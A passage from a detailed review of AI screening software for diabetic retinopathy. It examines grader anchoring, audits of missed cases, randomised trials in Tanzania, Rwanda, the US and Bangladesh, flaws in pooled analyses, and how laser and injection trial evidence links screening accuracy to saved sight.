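*Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary published with the study, calls the expected benefits, such as better attendance and less work for graders, "implied but unproven". It also points out that the Thai programme's usual graders are not retina specialists. If those graders did the second reading, the pathway's specificity might be lower than in the study.

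The Thai experience influenced a later programme in Tanzania, described in *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme* (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024). The team chose SELENA+ partly because it works without an internet connection. Tanzanian law also forbids sending patients' images abroad without a formal agreement, which ruled out most cloud-based products. The software was installed on a laptop, so the programme's medical photographer could give patients their results immediately, and had to start explaining them and answering questions.

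The change also removed an informal check for other eye diseases. A human grader who noticed signs of glaucoma would have referred the patient, but the software checks only for diabetic disease. Macdonald and colleagues consider other eye diseases outside the purpose of diabetic screening, since British patients are also told to have routine eye checks. That is reasonable where people can get such checks, but Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, and the screening photograph may be the only eye examination many patients there have.

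### How the software's output changes graders

Anchoring is the tendency to rely on information already given, here the software's result, when making one's own judgement. In the example of 10,000 people, suppose that graders who know the software has flagged a photograph confirm 99% of the real cases instead of 95%, and 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%. The pathway then refers 940 people with disease and 360 without. Its sensitivity rises from 90% to 94%, but it sends four times as many healthy people to hospital.

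Hiding the software's result from graders should reduce this effect but may not remove it. Under the proposal for England, second graders would see every set of photographs the software flagged and 10% of those it cleared. In the example, they would see 2,750 flagged sets and 725 cleared ones, so a grader who assumed that every set had been flagged would be right about four times in five.

The most detailed evidence on how graders react to the software comes from Navarre in Spain. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme there in which four trained general practitioners (GPs) read the photographs first. They send suspicious or ungradable ones to an ophthalmologist, who decides whether the patient needs an examination in person. Since July 2020, the GPs have seen a proposal from the hospital's own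 software, NaIA-RD, before they assess the images.

Several features of the design encourage GPs to agree with the software. If the GP accepts the proposal, the system writes the clinical report. When the software proposes a referral for retinopathy, it circles the suspected lesions. It also displays a score that the developers rescaled so that 0.5 marks the threshold for referral. For retinopathy, that threshold is an estimated probability of only 10%, so a GP who read the score as a probability would think disease much more likely than the software estimated.

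Agreement between the GPs and the software rose from a kappa of 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. The GPs still differed greatly in the figures for July 2020 to 2023.

| | Patients' photographs read | Software's referral proposals followed | Patients sent to the ophthalmologist | Patients booked for examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| GP 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
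| GP 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| GP 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

GP 3, who usually followed the software, found more than three times as many patients needing examination as GP 1, who usually overruled it. The GPs received photographs at random from the same population, so this is fairly good evidence that GP 1 was missing patients. The evidence would be stronger if the figures were broken down by year, because examinations peaked in 2021 and the GPs may not have worked equally in every year.

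An ophthalmologist also reviewed 328 cases from 2020 and 2021 in which a GP had graded the disease as mild and overruled a proposal to refer. The ophthalmologist, who did not know the earlier grades, judged 306 of them (93%) referable, so more anchoring on the proposals would have improved the GPs' decisions in this group.

### What the before-and-after figures can show

Pinto and colleagues also compared 2022–2023 with 2018–2019, before the software arrived. The GPs' average referral rate fell by 13.3%, while the share of all screened patients booked for an examination rose from 3.08% to 4.65%. The study had no group of GPs working without the software over the same years, and several other changes could have produced the same pattern. If the software did produce it by helping GPs choose the right patients, that would be a good result.

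- **Better photographs.** The software classed 12.2% of patients' photographs as ungradable in 2019, 20.9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023. GPs are supposed to refer ungradable photographs, so an improvement in quality could have reduced referrals by itself.
- **The pandemic.** Patients who missed screening in 2020 may have returned with more advanced disease, which would increase the number of examinations.
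- **An unusually low starting point.** The examination rate had fallen to 2.58% by 2019. The later rate was similar to that of the programme's first years, so part of the rise may have been a return to normal.
- **The ophthalmologists' decisions.** If they became more cautious, they would have booked more examinations for the same disease. The total also includes patients whom nurses referred for high eye pressure.

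The study counted examinations booked rather than disease confirmed at them, so even a rise in bookings caused by the software wouldn't prove that GPs were detecting more disease. A masked panel could check this by grading random samples of photographs from both periods. Better still, the programme could show GPs the software's proposal for a random half of patients and hide it for the rest.

Pinto and colleagues suggest that the software could safely replace the GPs. They calculate that this would have cut the number of readings from 26,318 to 6,125, but nearly all the readings avoided would have been ones done by GPs. Ophthalmologists, who are scarcer, would have received 26.9% of patients' photographs instead of 14.6%, increasing their work by more than 80%.

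The safety claim relies on the GPs having found no sight-threatening retinopathy that the software missed. They referred only 180 patients whom the software had cleared, and nearly all of those had no disease, mild disease or ungradable photographs. But GPs are a weak check on the software. In a sample of 122 patients from before the software was introduced, GPs had found 43% of those who needed referral, while the software found 94%. After July 2020, GPs also saw the software's all-clear before looking at the photograph. Disease that both missed would not appear in these records.

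### Re-grading the negatives

After launch, graders can find such disease only by re-reading photographs the software has cleared. Suppose a programme has 50,000 negative results in a year and graders re-read a random 5,000, the same 10% that England already rechecks for human graders. The table shows what they could expect to find at different miss rates, assuming they recognise every missed case.

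| True miss rate among negatives | Missed in all 50,000 | Expected in the 5,000 re-read | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.06% | 30 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.02% | 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 0.5 | 59% |

If the graders find no missed cases in the 5,000 photographs they re-read, the true miss rate is probably no higher than about 0.06%, so up to about 30 patients could still have been missed in the year. This limit comes from a rule of thumb that puts the highest plausible miss rate at 3/*n* when *n* photographs are re-read and no missed cases are found. If the miss rate is *r*, the chance of finding none is about e^(−*nr*), which falls to 5% when *nr* is 3. If the graders find five missed cases, the best estimate is 50 missed patients in the year, but anything from about 16 to 117 is plausible.

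Whether a miss rate of 0.1% is low depends on how much disease the software found. Missing 50 people gives a sensitivity of 99% if the software correctly flagged 4,950 others, but 90% if it correctly flagged only 450.

The last row of the table matters for proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage of the disease. If the software cleared five people who had it, the audit would more likely than not find none of them. A programme could improve its chances of finding them by also re-reading negatives that scored just below the threshold or came from patients with poor eyesight. It would have to count these separately, because including them would inflate the estimated miss rate for negatives in general.

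Re-graders with a specificity of 99% would wrongly report disease in about 50 of the 5,000 photographs, ten times the number of real misses if the software missed disease in 0.1% of them. A panel needs to settle the reported cases before anyone calculates a miss rate. Anchoring can also bias the audit, since a grader who knows that the software cleared every photograph may expect to find nothing. Mixing in some flagged photographs without identifying them would help reduce this bias.

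### An audit in India

Brant, Singh and colleagues audited Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 patients (*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). They randomly sampled 4,537 patients, with one image for each. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. Many of the researchers worked for Google, and others worked at Aravind Eye Hospital in India.

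They also report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0% for the same disease. The two results are compatible because the system graded every severe case it missed as moderate. These patients counted as errors in the sensitivity figure, but a clinic that refers everyone with moderate disease would still have referred them. If the clinic gives moderate cases later appointments, though, the wrong grade could delay urgent treatment.

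The 0% is also an estimate from a sample. If 300 of the sampled patients had severe or proliferative disease, finding no important misses would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1%. Sampling from all patients, as Brant and colleagues did, measures both sensitivity and specificity directly. Re-reading only negatives is a more efficient way to look for misses, because readers spend no time on patients the software has already flagged.

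Brant and colleagues recommend clinical monitoring of all such systems after launch, with published results. A single audit covers only the period and clinics it sampled.

### When the software changes

Manufacturers regularly update most screening software, and an update may change the algorithm itself, according to the National Screening Committee's review. An audit of the old version is then weak evidence about the new one. If an update is installed halfway through the year in the example above, the 5,000 re-read negatives are split into two samples of about 2,500. If neither sample contains a miss, the upper limit for each version is 0.12%, twice the limit for a single version used all year.

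Before a programme switches to a new version of the software, it can run the old and new versions on the same stored photographs. If they disagreed on 400 of 50,000 patients, a masked panel could grade only those 400 and count the cases that each version detected and the other missed. The panel would not find cases that both versions missed, so this comparison can't replace a random audit of negatives.

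Performance can also change while the software stays the same, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera or loses an experienced photographer. The Navarre team ran an automatic check that alerted them if the previous month's data differed significantly from what they expected. Such checks take little work because nobody has to grade photographs, and a jump in ungradable photographs like the one in 2020 and 2021 is easy to see. They are much less useful for detecting a fall in sensitivity. If 5% of patients have referable disease and sensitivity drops from 95% to 85%, the share of patients flagged falls by only half a percentage point, which a small change in the patients or the photographs could easily hide.

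## Testing whether using the software changes care

An audit can show how well the software works in a clinic that has adopted it, but not what would have happened to the same patients without it. The intervention effect is the difference in outcomes between using the software and not using it in the same population. This difference includes the effects of everything else that changes along with the software, such as who tells patients their results and how long they wait.

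Suppose 1,000 people with referable retinopathy come for screening. The service detects 90% of them, and 20% of those it detects go on to see a specialist.

| | Detected | Share of those detected who attend | Seen by a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current service | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Better detection | 950 | 20% | 190 |
| Better attendance | 900 | 40% | 360 |

Raising detection to 95% gets ten more people to a specialist, while doubling attendance gets 180 more. A study of sensitivity would measure only the first improvement. It couldn't show how large that improvement would be in a particular district, because that depends on how much disease the existing service already finds.

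Specificity has the same limitation. If the service also screens 9,000 people without referable disease and has a specificity of 90%, it wrongly refers 900 of them. If 20% of those 900 attend, 180 people make an unnecessary visit, and if 40% attend, 360 do. Anything that persuades more people with referable disease to attend will probably also persuade more people without it.

Researchers can't put the same patients through both policies, so they need a second group that resembles the first, which they can get by assigning people at random. The before-and-after figures from Navarre had no such comparison group, so several other changes could explain them.

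### Tanzania: detection and attendance together

In October 2026 LSHTM announced the result of a trial with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Researchers randomly assigned half of them to screening with SELENA+ and half to the existing service. Among people with referable disease, 35.9% of the software group saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group. Most people with referable disease in the software group still didn't see a specialist in that time.

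According to the protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the English graders would decide who had referable disease in both groups. Anyone with referable disease whom the software or the local grader missed therefore stayed in the denominator of the attendance rate, normally as a non-attender. This is a strength of the design, because if the researchers had counted only the people each service referred, a grader who found only the most obvious disease could have had an excellent attendance rate.

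The result therefore depends on both detection and attendance. SELENA+ had a sensitivity of about 92% in the comparison of four systems in Kilimanjaro. If it did as well in the trial, about 39% of the people it detected attended. The local graders were trainee ophthalmologists. If they also detected 92% of cases, 20% of the people they detected attended, and attendance explains the whole effect. If they detected 60%, 30% of those people attended, and better detection explains about half of the effect. The researchers planned to collect both sets of grades for every photograph, so they can check which assumption is closer to the truth.

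The planners had expected the software to raise attendance from 42% to 56%. The 42% came from people the same programme had referred in earlier years, so it left out anyone the programme had missed. That may partly explain why the comparison group's figure was so much lower. The planners also expected about 266 people with referable disease in each group. If that was roughly right, about 95 people attended in one group and 48 in the other, and the confidence interval for the 17.7-percentage-point difference runs from about 10 to 25 points.

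Some of the difference may be due to timing. People in the comparison group typically waited two to four weeks for a result, which left them four to six of the eight weeks to attend. The researchers chose eight weeks because a shorter period would have favoured the software even more. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that attenders in the software group came an average of 10.9 days after screening, compared with 36.9 days in the other group. Given that later average, some people in the comparison group probably came after the eight weeks ended. Because retinopathy usually advances slowly, the delay would have done most of them little harm. A count at six or twelve months would show how much of the difference lasts.

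### Rwanda: a wait of a few days

An earlier trial in Rwanda, RAIDERS, published by Mathenge and colleagues in 2022, came closer to testing speed alone. The software screened 827 people and found 275 of them referable, according to the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*. The researchers then randomised those 275 people into two groups. One group received the software's result immediately, and the other received a human grader's result by text message and telephone three to five days later. In the first group, 70 of 136 people (51.5%) attended, compared with 55 of 139 (39.6%) in the second.

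The difference of 11.9 points is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). If one fewer person in the first group had attended, *p* would have been above the usual threshold of 0.05. A simple calculation gives a confidence interval from almost zero to about 24 points. Everyone in the trial had a positive result from the software, so the trial could not measure any effect on detection. Some of the extra visits were probably by people whose results were false positives.

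In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) treat RAIDERS as isolating the effect of a faster result. The trial nearly does this, but the first group also received a colour-coded report showing how severe the disease was. The effect was smaller than in Tanzania, which makes sense if waiting puts people off, since the comparison group waited days in Rwanda and weeks in Tanzania. But the two trials also counted different people, so their results are not directly comparable.

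### ACCESS: an examination during the diabetes appointment

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports ACCESS, an American trial that randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a children's diabetes centre. One group had an eye examination by IDx-DR at the centre. The other received a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted talk about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the software group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group.

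The 100% was nearly guaranteed because staff could do the examination on the spot, while the other families had to arrange another appointment. Avoiding that extra trip benefits families, but a camera in the clinic and a human grader elsewhere would have avoided it too. Wolf and colleagues considered comparing the software with remote human grading but chose referral because it is standard care. They recommend that future trials make that comparison.

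They also report that 64% of the software group "completed follow-through" with an eye care provider, compared with 22% of the other group. This second result needs more caution because the two percentages have different denominators.

| | Software group | Referral group |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 81 | 82 |
| Visited an eye care provider after referral | 16 | 18 |
| Published percentage | 64% (16 of the 25 with a positive result) | 22% (18 of 82) |
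| Percentage of the whole group | 20% | 22% |

The 25 people had just learned that the software had found signs of disease, whereas the 82 knew only that they were due for a check, so it's not surprising that a larger share of the 25 went. Counting everyone randomised, about the same share of each trial arm made a visit.

The software's advantage was in selecting which patients made the visits. None of the 18 visitors in the referral group had diabetic eye disease. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the software group's photographs, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about ten of its 25 positive results were correct and 15 were false alarms. If patients with correct results and patients with false alarms were equally likely to attend, about six of the software group's 16 visitors had disease. This difference, from a similar number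 of visits, is encouraging for a busy eye service, but the numbers are very small.

### Bangladesh: more patients through the clinic

Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) studied specialists' time in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*. Abràmoff, whose financial ties to the software's manufacturer go back to the 2018 trial, is also an author of the ACCESS paper. The team randomised 105 days at a Bangladeshi clinic with three specialists. On all 105 days, the software examined eligible patients with diabetes. On 51 of them, the patients it cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, every patient saw a specialist regardless of the result.

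The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on software days, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. Rates calculated from the published totals differ slightly from these, probably because the published rates are averages of daily figures.

| | Software days | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist hours | 763 | 819 |
| Patients with diabetes who saw a specialist | 858 | 920 |
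| Patients who went home on the software's result | 331 | 0 |
| Specialist visits per hour | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| All completed visits per hour | 1.56 | 1.12 |

The specialists saw patients with diabetes at the same rate on both kinds of day. The entire increase came from the 331 people who went home without seeing a specialist. The clinic always had more patients waiting than it could see, so other patients with diabetes, who were not eligible for the software's examination, took their places. In a clinic with fixed appointments, managers would have to book extra patients to get the same benefit.

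If the new patients needed specialists more than the 331 did, treatment should have increased. The specialists scheduled an average of 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease on days with the software and 0.70 on days without it. The trial was too small to show whether the software affected treatment, since the results are compatible with anything from about 0.4 fewer treatments a day to 0.2 more. So far there is evidence of more completed visits, but not of more treatment.

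Counting the 331 as completed visits also assumes that the software's all-clear was as reliable as a specialist's. Compared with human grading, the software had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0%. At those rates, about six of the 331 would have had referable disease. All 331 said they were satisfied with getting their result from the software, but patients without symptoms can't tell whether it missed disease.

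### Separating the software from the immediate result

The two groups in Tanzania differed in three ways. In one group, software rather than a trainee ophthalmologist read the images, patients got the result immediately instead of weeks later, and counselling took place face to face instead of by telephone. The researchers used the same counselling script for both groups. It explained what retinopathy is and how referral works, and stressed that treatment is safe and effective.

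Any of the three differences could have raised attendance. The telephone may have been a particular obstacle because, according to the protocol, older and poorer people in the area often have little or no access to one. Some people in the comparison group may never have received their result, in which case the trial partly measured the benefit of reaching patients at all.

A health ministry choosing between the old service and the new one can use the result directly, since it would be adopting the whole package. Tanzania's ministry, which collaborated on the trial, has committed to using such software in several regions. The result is much less helpful to a ministry deciding whether to buy software or send a human grader with the camera. That ministry needs a factorial trial, in which researchers vary the reader and the timing separately. The attendance figures in this example are invented.

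| | Result and counselling by telephone, three weeks later | Result and counselling on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Human grader | 18% | 34% |
| Software | 20% | 36% |

In this example, giving the result on the spot adds 16 percentage points whether a person or the software reads the photographs, and using the software instead of a human grader adds two. If human grading on the spot had produced only 22%, the choice of reader would matter a great deal. To separate the effect of speed from that of personal contact, the researchers could add a group that hears its result immediately but is counselled later by telephone. Leigh and colleagues call for factorial trials of this kind. A trial as large as the Tanzanian one would have a fair chance of detecting a ten-point difference between readers. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 9,000 people with referable disease for each type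 of reader, so such a trial is unlikely.

Fast human grading might well achieve the same attendance. Leigh and colleagues point out that a grader in the clinic, or one reading photographs remotely during the visit, can also give immediate results. The trial's registration, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, gives an enrolment period of nearly 18 months, which works out at about 31 participants a week. One trained grader could read that many sets of photographs in a day or two, but getting the grader, or a reliable internet connection, to 24 hospitals is difficult. A laptop with offline software avoids both problems, which may be the best argument for using it there even if a human grader on the spot would achieve the same attendance.

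### Johns Hopkins: comparing clinics over time

Where nobody has randomised patients, a controlled before-and-after study is the next best design. Huang and colleagues (2024) did one at Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American health system. They compared primary care sites that adopted IDx-DR with sites that didn't, measuring the share of patients with diabetes who had their annual eye screening. The 2021 figures in the table come from *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025), and the 2019 figures are calculated from the reported changes.

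| | 2019 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that adopted the software | 47.1% | 54.5% | +7.4 points |
| Other sites | 40.6% | 40.3% | −0.3 points |

Subtracting one change from the other gives an estimated effect of 7.7 percentage points, or 770 more people screened for every 10,000 with diabetes. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the sites equally, but not of anything else that influenced only the sites with the software. Those sites weren't chosen at random, and managers may have put the software where staff were already keen to improve screening. The pandemic also fell between the two years, and some clinics may have recovered from it faster than others.

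An examination by the software counted as an annual screening, so part of the increase is automatic, as in ACCESS. The increase is far smaller than the 78 points in ACCESS, probably because the Johns Hopkins figures cover all the patients at a site, including those the software never examined. The 7.7 points are the more realistic estimate of how much screening would rise if a health system bought the software.

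### Pooling the studies

Rahmati and colleagues pooled six studies with 20,108 patients and reported an odds ratio of 1.89 for follow-up attendance with the software (95% confidence interval 1.78 to 2.01). However, 17,590 of the patients came from Johns Hopkins, where the outcome was annual screening, not attendance after a referral. Rahmati and colleagues also used only the 2021 rates from Johns Hopkins, which differed by 14.2 points between sites with and without the software. About 6.5 points of that gap already existed in 2019, before any site could have benefited from the software.

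An odds ratio also makes an effect seem larger than it is when the outcome is common. It compares the number of people who attend for each person who doesn't, so screening rates of 54.5% and 40.3% give an odds ratio of 1.77, although the first rate is only 1.35 times the second. The pooled odds ratio of 1.89 is lower than the separate ones for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), when an average would normally fall between them. The overall analysis probably gave nearly all the weight to Johns Hopkins because of its size, while the adult analysis spread the weight more evenly.

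Rahmati and colleagues seem to have mistaken the outcome of the RAIDERS trial for missing data. They rated the trial at high risk of bias, citing a 60.4% dropout rate, but that is exactly the share of the comparison group who did not attend (84 of 139). Leigh and colleagues rated the same trial at low risk of bias.

The review by Leigh and colleagues also covered six studies but left out Johns Hopkins. It found that people screened with the software were 1.89 times as likely to attend after referral, with a much wider confidence interval of 1.18 to 3.03. The earlier 1.89 was a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, so the match is a coincidence. Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low. Only two of the six studies, RAIDERS and ACCESS, were randomised. The search ended in February 2025, before the Tanzanian result.

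Several of the studies favoured the software in ways that had nothing to do with reading photographs:

- ACCESS entered the analysis as 64% against 22%, with the mismatched denominators.
- In an American study by Liu and colleagues, 55.4% of patients attended after a positive result from the software, compared with 18.7% of earlier patients whom doctors had referred without any screening. Staff also telephoned the software group to book appointments.
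- In a Thai study, the software sent automatic text reminders before the appointment. Leigh and colleagues give two different attendance rates for its comparison group, 70.9% and 77.3%.
- A study at Stanford counted only appointments at the university's own eye institute, so anybody who went elsewhere looked like a non-attender.

The largest gains, of about 37 to 42 points, came from ACCESS and the study by Liu and colleagues, which both compared people who had a positive result with people who had no result. Only about a fifth of patients had attended before in these settings, and Leigh and colleagues suggest that the software helps most in services with poor attendance. But in Tanzania, where attendance in the comparison group was just as low but everyone had screening, the gain was 18 points. The type of comparison may therefore explain the pattern better than the type of service.

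All the studies found higher attendance with the software, so the true effect is unlikely to be zero. Two randomised trials compared the software with human grading of photographs and found that it raised attendance by 12 and 18 percentage points. These are the best estimates for a service that already photographs patients and has people grade the pictures.

### Treatment, sight and harm

None of the four trials was designed to measure sight. The Tanzanian team planned to record which patients were offered treatment and which started it, but warned in its protocol that the trial was too small to test for a difference in treatment or vision. With perhaps 50 extra people reaching the hospital, and only some of them needing laser treatment or injections straight away, the trial could easily miss a worthwhile difference. The Bangladeshi trial counted scheduled treatments, some of which patients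 may not have received.

The Tanzanian team also planned to count the people without referable disease who attended because of a false alarm. In the earlier comparison in Kilimanjaro, SELENA+ had a specificity of 72.9%, so it would wrongly flag about 271 of every 1,000 people without referable disease. If 39% of those flagged attended, the same rate as for patients with disease in the calculation above, about 106 people would travel unnecessarily. The fair comparison is with the number under human grading, which depends on the trainees' specificity and on how many of the people they refer attend.

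False reassurance is harder to measure, because patients who are wrongly cleared go home. The Tanzanian trial had a safeguard against it. Trainees graded every photograph, including those the software had cleared, and a senior grader reviewed any in which a trainee had found referable disease. If the senior grader agreed, staff contacted the patient. This was right for a trial, but a programme that adopts the software to save graders' time would not have the safeguard, so its patients could come to more harm than those in the trial.

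To measure that harm, researchers would have to follow the people each service had cleared. They could invite a random sample from both groups back after a year or two, examine everyone in the same way, and count how many had developed advanced disease. They could also check how many had returned for their next routine screening. A patient who hears in person that the software found nothing might be more willing to come back, or might decide there is no need.

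## Inferring saved sight from accuracy and treatment trials

Trials of screening software have counted visits to specialists, as in Tanzania, where LSHTM reported that attendance almost doubled. None was large enough to count the people who kept their sight. Anyone who claims that the software saves sight therefore has to infer it from linked evidence, which combines two kinds of research. Accuracy studies measure how many people with disease the software finds, and treatment trials measure how much sight such people keep if doctors treat them.

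In *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?*, Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) explain when a new test's benefit to patients can safely be inferred from its accuracy and existing treatment trials. If the new test finds the same patients as the test it would replace, but with fewer false alarms or more safely, accuracy studies are enough, because treatment trials have already shown what happens to those patients. If the new test is more sensitive, it also finds people whom the old test missed, and the treatment trials may not have included anyone like them. Lord, Irwig and Simes would then want a randomised trial, unless there is good reason to think that the extra patients have the same kind of disease or that treatment works equally well across the whole range of disease.

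The extra patients found by a more sensitive test often have milder disease. In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues give the example of CT scans for blood clots in the lung, which pick up a milder range of disease than the older scans did. Treatment might do these extra patients more harm than good.

For retinal screening software, the inference requires four things to be true:

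1. The software finds at least as much disease as the current method does, in the population that will use it.
2. The people it finds resemble the people in the treatment trials.
3. Treatment does these people more good than harm, by enough to outweigh any harm to people with false alarms.
4. People with a positive result receive the treatment in time.

*Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* lists similar requirements for any test that finds extra cases, and calls for a randomised trial if the evidence for them is too weak. The London comparison is evidence that some systems meet the first requirement. The last can go unmet for most patients. Nearly two-thirds of the people with referable disease in the Tanzanian software group had not seen a specialist after eight weeks. Evidence for the other two has to come from the treatment trials.

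Official agencies disagree about how far to trust this kind of argument. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* reviewed their published methods and found that the British, American, Australian and Dutch agencies it covered use linked evidence. The German and Swedish ones mainly want direct evidence of health effects, and the German institute may commission new research if there is none.

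### How Australia used linked evidence

Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC) advises the government on which services public insurance should cover. In 2014 it considered coverage for retinal photographs in general practice, with no software involved. MSAC's *Non-mydriatic retinal photography (NMP) in people with diagnosed diabetes* (2014) reports that there was no direct evidence of effectiveness, so the committee relied on linked evidence.

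Across seven studies, the photographs had a pooled sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 74% for any retinopathy, measured against an examination by an eye specialist. In an American randomised trial of 596 people, 94% of those offered photography had an eye screening within a year, compared with 56% of those told to see an eye care provider. MSAC concluded that there was a "convincing causal pathway" to better health and supported public funding.

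One link in the evidence was weaker than the others because ophthalmologists or retina specialists had read the photographs in all the accuracy studies, whereas GPs could read them in the proposed service. In six studies that compared the two kinds of reader, agreement between them (kappa) ranged from 0.40 to 0.95. MSAC therefore asked for training and quality control, and suggested paying separately for taking a photograph and for reading it, so that a specialist could do the reading.

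The estimated benefit also depended heavily on what photography would replace. In the economic model, photography cost about 51,600 Australian dollars per case of blindness prevented, compared with no eye test. Compared with a full examination by an optometrist or ophthalmologist, it was slightly cheaper and slightly less effective. The prevented cases were model estimates, not observed outcomes.

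### What laser treatment achieved

The evidence that treatment saves sight is strongest for proliferative retinopathy. In the 1970s, the American Diabetic Retinopathy Study (DRS) enrolled more than 1,700 people who had proliferative disease in at least one eye or severe earlier-stage disease in both. Doctors treated one randomly chosen eye of each patient with a laser and left the other untreated. The laser scatters small burns across the outer retina, which makes the new vessels shrink but also causes some loss of side vision.

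The later ETDRS trial enrolled 3,711 people and compared early scatter treatment in one eye with deferred treatment in the other, which doctors examined every four months. The investigators also tested a more targeted laser treatment for oedema near the centre of the macula.

| Eyes | Outcome | Untreated or deferred | Treated at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRS, all eyes | Severe visual loss within 2 years | 16% | 6% |
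| DRS, high-risk proliferative disease | Severe visual loss within 2 years | 26% | 11% |
| DRS, severe disease not yet proliferative | Severe visual loss within 2 years | 3% | 3% |
| ETDRS, scatter treatment | Severe visual loss within 5 years | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| ETDRS, significant macular oedema | Moderate visual loss within 3 years | 24% | 12% |

Treating about seven eyes with high-risk proliferative disease prevented one case of severe visual loss within two years. Severe visual loss meant being unable, at two visits in a row, to read at 5 feet what a normal eye can read at 200 feet.

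Both trials used graded stereo photographs to decide who was eligible, which makes it unusually easy to link screening accuracy to the trеatment results. In many fields, a new test measures something different from what the trial doctors used to choose patients. Here, a grader or program that recognises new vessels in a photograph detects the same sign that made an eye eligible for the DRS. The match isn't perfect, because the trials used seven stereo fields and screening uses one or two flat photographs, but new vessels visible in an ordinary screening photograph are very unlikely to be a harmless kind that the trials left out.

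The benefit may be smaller today because diabetes care has improved. If the two-year risk for a high-risk eye were 13% instead of 26%, and laser treatment reduced it by the same proportion, treatment would save sight in about seven or eight of every 100 eyes instead of 15. The trials also counted eyes rather than people, and a person who loses sight in one eye can usually still read and get around with the other.

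Suppose that 10,000 people are screened and 100 of them have high-risk proliferative disease in one eye. Suppose also that 60% of those whose disease is detected receive laser treatment, and that it works as well as it did in the DRS. If software detects 97 of the 100, about 58 receive treatment and nearly nine eyes escape severe visual loss over two years. In a district with no other screening, most of that benefit could be due to the software, though some of the 100 would have seen a doctor anyway. If human graders were already detecting 95 of them, the software would save about one extra eye for every 55,000 people screened. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the next year's screening would detect many of the people missed this year.

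### Treating milder disease

Most people with referable retinopathy don't have new vessels. Trials of injections have tested whether treating them early protects their sight.

Protocol W, a trial run by an American research network and published in 2021 and 2023, enrolled people with ETDRS levels 43 to 53, roughly the English pre-proliferative grade, R2. None had oedema at the centre of the macula. Their eyes received either injections of aflibercept, one of the drugs for macular oedema, or sham injections, in which the doctor presses an empty syringe against the eye. PANORAMA, a trial by the drug's manufacturer, enrolled people in the upper part of the same range. In both trials, doctors could treat eyes in the sham group once complications appeared.

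| | Complications, sham group | Complications, injected groups | Difference in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol W, 2 years | 44% | 16% | None that mattered |
| Protocol W, 4 years | 57% | 34% | None (average loss of 2.4 letters with sham, 2.7 with the drug) |
| PANORAMA, about 2 years | 50% | 16–19% | None that mattered |

Complications here mean proliferative disease or oedema at the centre of the macula, although the trials defined them slightly differently. In Protocol W, about four eyes had to be treated, with eight injections each over the first two years, to prevent one complication in that time. At four years, however, patients in the sham group could see just as well. Treating complications promptly apparently protected their sight as well as preventive treatment would have.

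These results change the main reason for detecting R2, which becomes to watch the patient more closely and treat proliferative disease as soon as it appears. The ETDRS results fit this, since only 3.7% of the eyes whose treatment was deferred had severe visual loss in five years. But everyone in these trials was closely observed, so the trials can't show how much sight close observation saves compared with a routine appointment in a year or two. That part of the case for detecting R2 depends on what is known about its prognosis.

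How much treatment helps people with macular oedema depends on how well they can see. Protocol V (2019) enrolled 702 people with oedema at the centre of the macula and good vision, 20/25 or better. Their doctors gave them immediate injections, immediate laser treatment, or no treatment unless their vision got worse. After two years, 16% of the injection group, 17% of the laser group and 19% of the observation group had lost at least five letters on an eye chart, differences small enough to be due to chance. Two-thirds of the observation group had needed no injections.

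People whose sight has already suffered benefit from injections. In the RISE trial of another drug, ranibizumab, 45% of people on the lower dose could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart after two years, compared with 18% of the sham group. The sham group then switched to the drug but improved much less than people who had started at once, so detecting this kind of oedema late probably leads to worse sight.

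A photograph alone does not show which of these groups a person belongs to. In the London study, three-quarters of the referable cases were maculopathy with only background retinopathy. Some of these people had reduced vision and would have benefited from treatment, others could safely have been watched, and some had no swelling on a scan. A system that finds more of these cases than human graders has higher sensitivity, but these are the extra cases that Lord, Irwig and Simes warn about, and the evidence that finding them saves sight is much weaker than it is for proliferative disease.

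### Overdiagnosis

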